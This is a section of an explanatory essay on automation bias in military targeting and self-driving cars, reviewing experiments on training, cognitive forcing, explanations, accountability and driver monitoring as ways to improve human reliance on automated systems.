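The case for speed is strongest when the enemy sets the deadline, as with an incoming missile, and weakest when the side using the software chooses when to attack. No enemy action forced the United States to hurry its decision about the school in Minab, which was a fixed building. An organisation can use the time that software saves to check the same number of targets more carefully or to attack many more, and the documents that promise speed seldom specify which.

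### Who pays, and who gets the blame

Even without a rival, an organisation may check too little because other people bear much of the harm. In the earlier example, a check costs £5 and prevents £8 of expected harm, so it is worth making. But if the deployer would bear only £2 of that harm and strangers the rest, the deployer saves money by skipping the check. People could make this choice with an entirely accurate view of the machine, so training them to calibrate their trust would not prevent it.

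Courts and regulators can hold companies responsible for some of the harm their self-driving cars cause. Cruise lost its permits and then its parent company's funding, and a jury ordered Tesla to pay damages over the Key Largo crash. Civilians have far less power over a foreign army that bombs them. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) argues that the main failure in AI-assisted targeting is not technological. According to the paper, armed forces nominally keep a human in the loop, but incentives, automation bias, political resistance to accountability and pressure from rivals undermine that person's oversight.

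*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest operator absorbs the blame for a failure over which she had limited control, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, suddenly leaving the pilots to fly by hand. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors and much less on how automation had made those errors more likely.

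The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits this pattern. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had left one operator alone in the car. They charged the operator with negligent homicide the next year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. But she had been watching a television show, so she was partly to blame. Elish's idea is most useful when it prompts investigators to ask how much control the operator had, but it would not excuse someone who had the time and information to act and didn't use them.

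Blame also affects the next decision. A company has less reason to redesign its car if it can blame a crash on an inattentive driver, and an army has less reason to slow its approvals if it can blame a wrongful strike on a careless analyst. Driverless cars make it harder to shift blame because there is no driver. After the San Francisco crash, the DMV suspended Cruise, and its chief executive resigned within weeks.

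An officer still has to activate an autonomous weapon. Under the Pentagon's new doctrine, commanders are responsible for the results, whatever automated tools they use. The UN experts' 2025 draft was broader. It stated that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines and that states should consider this across a weapon's entire life cycle, which would cover the people who designed it. Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted version no longer refers to design and development. If the rules cover only the weapon's use, the officer who activated it will be the easiest person to blame, even though others built it, tested it and rushed it into service.

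## Trials of ways to improve reliance

Making people more suspicious of a machine is easy but often does harm. In the hotel-review example, people who rejected more of the AI's answers at random discarded more right answers than wrong ones. A useful remedy has to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, or take away their choice of whether to rely on the machine.

### Letting people see the machine fail

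Trainers can prepare people for failures by staging some. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this on 23 engineering students who ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When something broke, a computer aid sounded an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid by calling up tank levels and flow rates, and had already spent four hours learning to find faults by hand.

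The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail. During training, it missed two of ten faults for half of the students and caught all ten for the rest. In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth.

Eighty percent of the students who had only heard the warning failed to notice the tenth fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. The students who had seen it miss faults had also been checking the readings more often while the aid was silent, about 19 times a minute instead of 14. That group had only 11 students, so the true share who would miss such a fault could be anywhere from 2% to 52%, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the groups.

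When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, only 22% of the students without this training overlooked it. They had learned almost as much from one real failure as the others had from the staged ones. The training is therefore most valuable where the first failure could kill someone, as with a self-driving car or an armed robot.

The intervention did not help when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. About 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Most of them hadn't checked everything they needed to, but a fifth had looked at every reading that proved the aid wrong and followed its advice anyway.

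Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which students saw the aid give wrong diagnoses instead of missing faults. The students then checked its diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't monitor the system more closely when the aid gave no alarm. People seem to learn about the specific failure they have seen. This limits what Tesla drivers could gain from the simulator practice that Allen suggested, because trainers can only stage failures they know about, and a software update can introduce new ones. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* recommends keeping designs consistent, especially in systems that are likely to be upgraded.

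Staged failures could also make people too suspicious. An aid that misses two faults in ten needs constant watching, but one that misses two in 10,000 may not. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that failures affect people more strongly than good experience does. A driver whose training was full of failures might therefore switch off a system that would have made her safer. The students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment could not switch off their aid, so the experiment could not detect this problem.

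### Teaching people about the bias

In the follow-up experiment, 144 students used a simplified cockpit. Skitka told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and another that they must. She taught a third group about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of all the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

| What people got | Errors of omission | Errors of commission |
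|---|---|---|
| Practice with an aid that missed faults (Bahner and colleagues) | Fell from 80% to 18% at the first miss | No change |
| A lesson about both errors (Skitka) | No change | Fell from 64% to 43% |
| An order to verify every instruction (Skitka) | No change | No significant change |
| "Verify" beside every instruction (Skitka) | No change | No change |

The lesson reduced automation bias, although *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* states that training cannot prevent it. But students who had just learned about the problem still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions, and nobody tested them again a month later to see whether the improvement lasted.

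People with general training in AI are also still vulnerable to its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 preprint, describes a randomised trial in which some doctors received wrong advice from a language model and others received only correct advice. All were free to ignore the advice. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that doctors given only correct advice scored 84.9%, and that wrong advice lowered scores by about 14 percentage points. It concludes that automation bias "isn't an education problem". The trial can't show that, because every doctor in it had received the training, and untrained doctors might have done even worse.

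### Making people think first

Designers can build a pause into the decision instead of relying on what people remember from a course. *Cognitive forcing* is anything that interrupts a quick, automatic judgement and makes a person think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists serve this purpose.

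Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions of forcing on 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the first version, people made their own choice before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change it. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or worked without AI.

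| Share of meals | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Same wrong ingredient as the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient, when the AI was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

On meals where the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than just waiting.

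Forcing also left the overall score almost unchanged. The bottom row of the table, a rough calculation from the published averages, suggests this was because people gained about 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong but lost about five when it was right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also points out that forcing reduced reliance on correct advice. If those gains and losses stayed the same, forcing would raise the overall score only if the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, forcing would lower the score by about four points.

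Forcing could still be worthwhile for an officer, because wrongly approving a strike can do far more harm than delaying a lawful one. But it would make a company's customers less satisfied. Buçinca and colleagues found that people least liked and trusted the designs that best protected them from the AI's errors. Forcing also helped people who enjoy mental effort more than it helped others. When the AI was wrong, they got both the ingredient and its replacement right 11% of the time with forcing, up from 2% without it. For everyone else, the rise from 3% to 6% was not statistically significant.

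Later evidence is mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, lists forcing among the methods with positive effects. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce bias in judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent. A pause may help only if people can reach a good answer themselves, as they can when looking for the rice on a plate. Few people can predict violence, even with more time to think.

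### Explanations and displayed confidence

People don't always use a machine's explanations to find errors in its reasoning, although designers often add them for that purpose. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment in which explanations from a language model made people rely more on both its right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation visibly contradicted itself.

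Explanations seem to help when they make the AI's answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* reports that in five experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task unaided. For example, an officer could take just a second to check an arrow pointing to a playground in drone footage, but checking a list of 40 weighted factors behind a suspect's score might take her longer than reading his file. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that when people answered questions with an AI's help, explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

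A machine can also display its level of certainty. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that the kind of explanation made no difference to people's confidence in their decisions, but that they were about a quarter of a point more confident, on a seven-point scale, when the AI displayed high certainty. This small effect is useful only if the machine tends to be right when it displays high certainty, and *AI, Take the Wheel* warns that modern neural networks are often confidently wrong.

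General warnings are less effective. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends disclaimers and extra clicks to slow people down. But the same review of AI advisors describes a 400-person trial that compared a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. The review concludes that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behavior. Making the advice harder to use changed how much people relied on it, but didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad.

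### Making people answer for their accuracy

People who expect to justify their decisions have a reason to check the machine. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made people accountable for their accuracy to test whether this reduces automation bias. In an Arizona State University thesis, Wilkins cites the experiment as evidence that accountability improves performance. Wilkins also cites a later experiment, apparently the one in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, in which 52 students tried to identify enemies in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time.

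Professional pilots responded less to being made accountable. Mosier and colleagues made some of them accountable during simulated flights and found no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did better, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Professionals answer for their mistakes every day, so an experimenter may not be able to add much pressure.

Accountability can improve accuracy only if someone finds out whether a decision was right. A pilot's employer can check a flight recorder, but an army often never learns who was in a building it destroyed. An officer's superiors can easily count how many targets she approves in an hour. If they judge her mainly on that number, accountability will encourage her to check targets less.

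### Watching the driver

Cars can monitor people as they drive, though carmakers can't question them after every trip. In the month-long study of 14 new Autopilot users by IIHS and MIT, if drivers kept ignoring the alerts, the car slowed to a stop and locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

The drivers received 3,858 warnings, or one about every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds, and only 72 warnings escalated. The alerts were very successful at getting a quick response, but the drivers had learned to do what the sensor required rather than to watch the road. About half of the warnings came while a driver had at least one hand on the wheel, which probably led people to treat them as a nuisance.

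One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so losing Autopilot for the rest of a trip evidently didn't stop that driver from ignoring the alerts on later trips. A longer ban might work better, but it could also take emergency steering help away from someone who is going to be distracted anyway.

General Motors' Super Cruise uses a camera to follow the driver's eyes, which is a better measure of attention than a sensor in the steering wheel. But a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else, and about half of regular Super Cruise users were still comfortable treating the car as self-driving. The alert study also didn't measure crashes, so it can't show whether monitoring made anyone safer. Tesla's disputed Autopilot recall relied on stronger warnings, and it is also unclear whether those made anyone safer.

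### Taking the decision away

If a car's automation works only where it is safe, drivers don't need to know where it is unsafe. After the fatal crash in Williston, the NTSB recommended that carmakers restrict partial automation to the conditions they had designed it for. Super Cruise, for instance, works only on roads that General Motors has approved.

In the earlier example of driving in snow, a perfect limit that handed every snowy trip to the driver would cut the errors from 29 to 17. If the limit missed a tenth of the snowy days and wrongly shut the system off on a twentieth of the clear ones, the errors would still fall to about 20.

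This works best when the car can check before the trip begins whether conditions are within its limits. If snow starts halfway, a partly automated car has to hand control to a driver who may not be ready. The software must also detect that conditions have changed, which Tesla's apparently failed to do in some cases of fog and glare. If a limit is too strict, so that the car won't drive itself in light rain, it may leave the driving to someone who is exhausted or drunk.

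Driverless operation goes further, because the passenger doesn't have to supervise the car. It is the only one of these remedies with a large public record, although Waymo's comparison with human drivers doesn't show how the same cars would have done under human supervision.

Someone still has to decide where self-driving cars may go. Engineers choose how much snow is too much, managers choose which cities to enter, and regulators choose whether to allow it. All of them can study millions of miles of driving instead of one person's 10,000, and they can take weeks over a decision that a driver would have to make in seconds. Their choices are also consistent, since every car applies the same limit.

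But a mistake then affects the whole fleet, as it did with the school buses. A company also earns money by widening the limits it sets, while strangers bear part of the risk. Cruise's managers had time and data but still misjudged how to run their cars and what to tell the regulator. Moving the judgement to organisations makes it easier to inspect and correct, if they publish enough for outsiders to do so.

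### Remedies in combat

Nobody has shown that the benefits of training, forcing or explanations last outside the laboratory. Bahner and colleagues tested their students the day they were trained, and Buçinca and colleagues' study took about 15 minutes. The alert study ran for a month on real roads, but the change that lasted was partly undesirable. The benefits of limits and driverless operation are more likely to last because they don't depend on anyone's memory or motivation.

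Governments have nevertheless put much of their hope in training. Kahn and colleagues cite a political declaration on military AI, endorsed by nearly 60 countries as of October 2024, that urges states to train the people who use or approve such systems to reduce automation bias. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians, but it isn't clear that training was the reason. The trials support training as a partial remedy, especially if it includes both missed threats and the kind of false alarm Patriot crews had seldom practised spotting.

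Training has a great advantage in combat because people do it beforehand. A forced 30-second pause would have taken up half the minute that the Patriot crew had to judge the Tornado. For decisions that fast, commanders have to set limits in advance, as Aegis captains can, for instance on the area, the duration and the kinds of target. These limits take no time during an attack, but they protect civilians only while the assumptions behind them hold, which is just one day in the ICRC's example of the bus.

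Planned strikes allow time for slower remedies. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using Maven in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. A force that saved that many staff could add 100 reviewers. If each reviewer checked ten targets for five minutes apiece, they would cover 1,000 targets in 50 minutes.

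The reviewers would need to describe each building from recent pictures before they saw its label in the database. In Skitka's study, adding a second crew member who saw the same prompts as the pilot made no difference. A reviewer who has not yet seen the machine's answer is a more independent check. If one had written "school" beside a listed naval base, the commander would have had a reason to stop. No armed force has published a trial of this, although one could be run by planting false entries in the target lists of an exercise.
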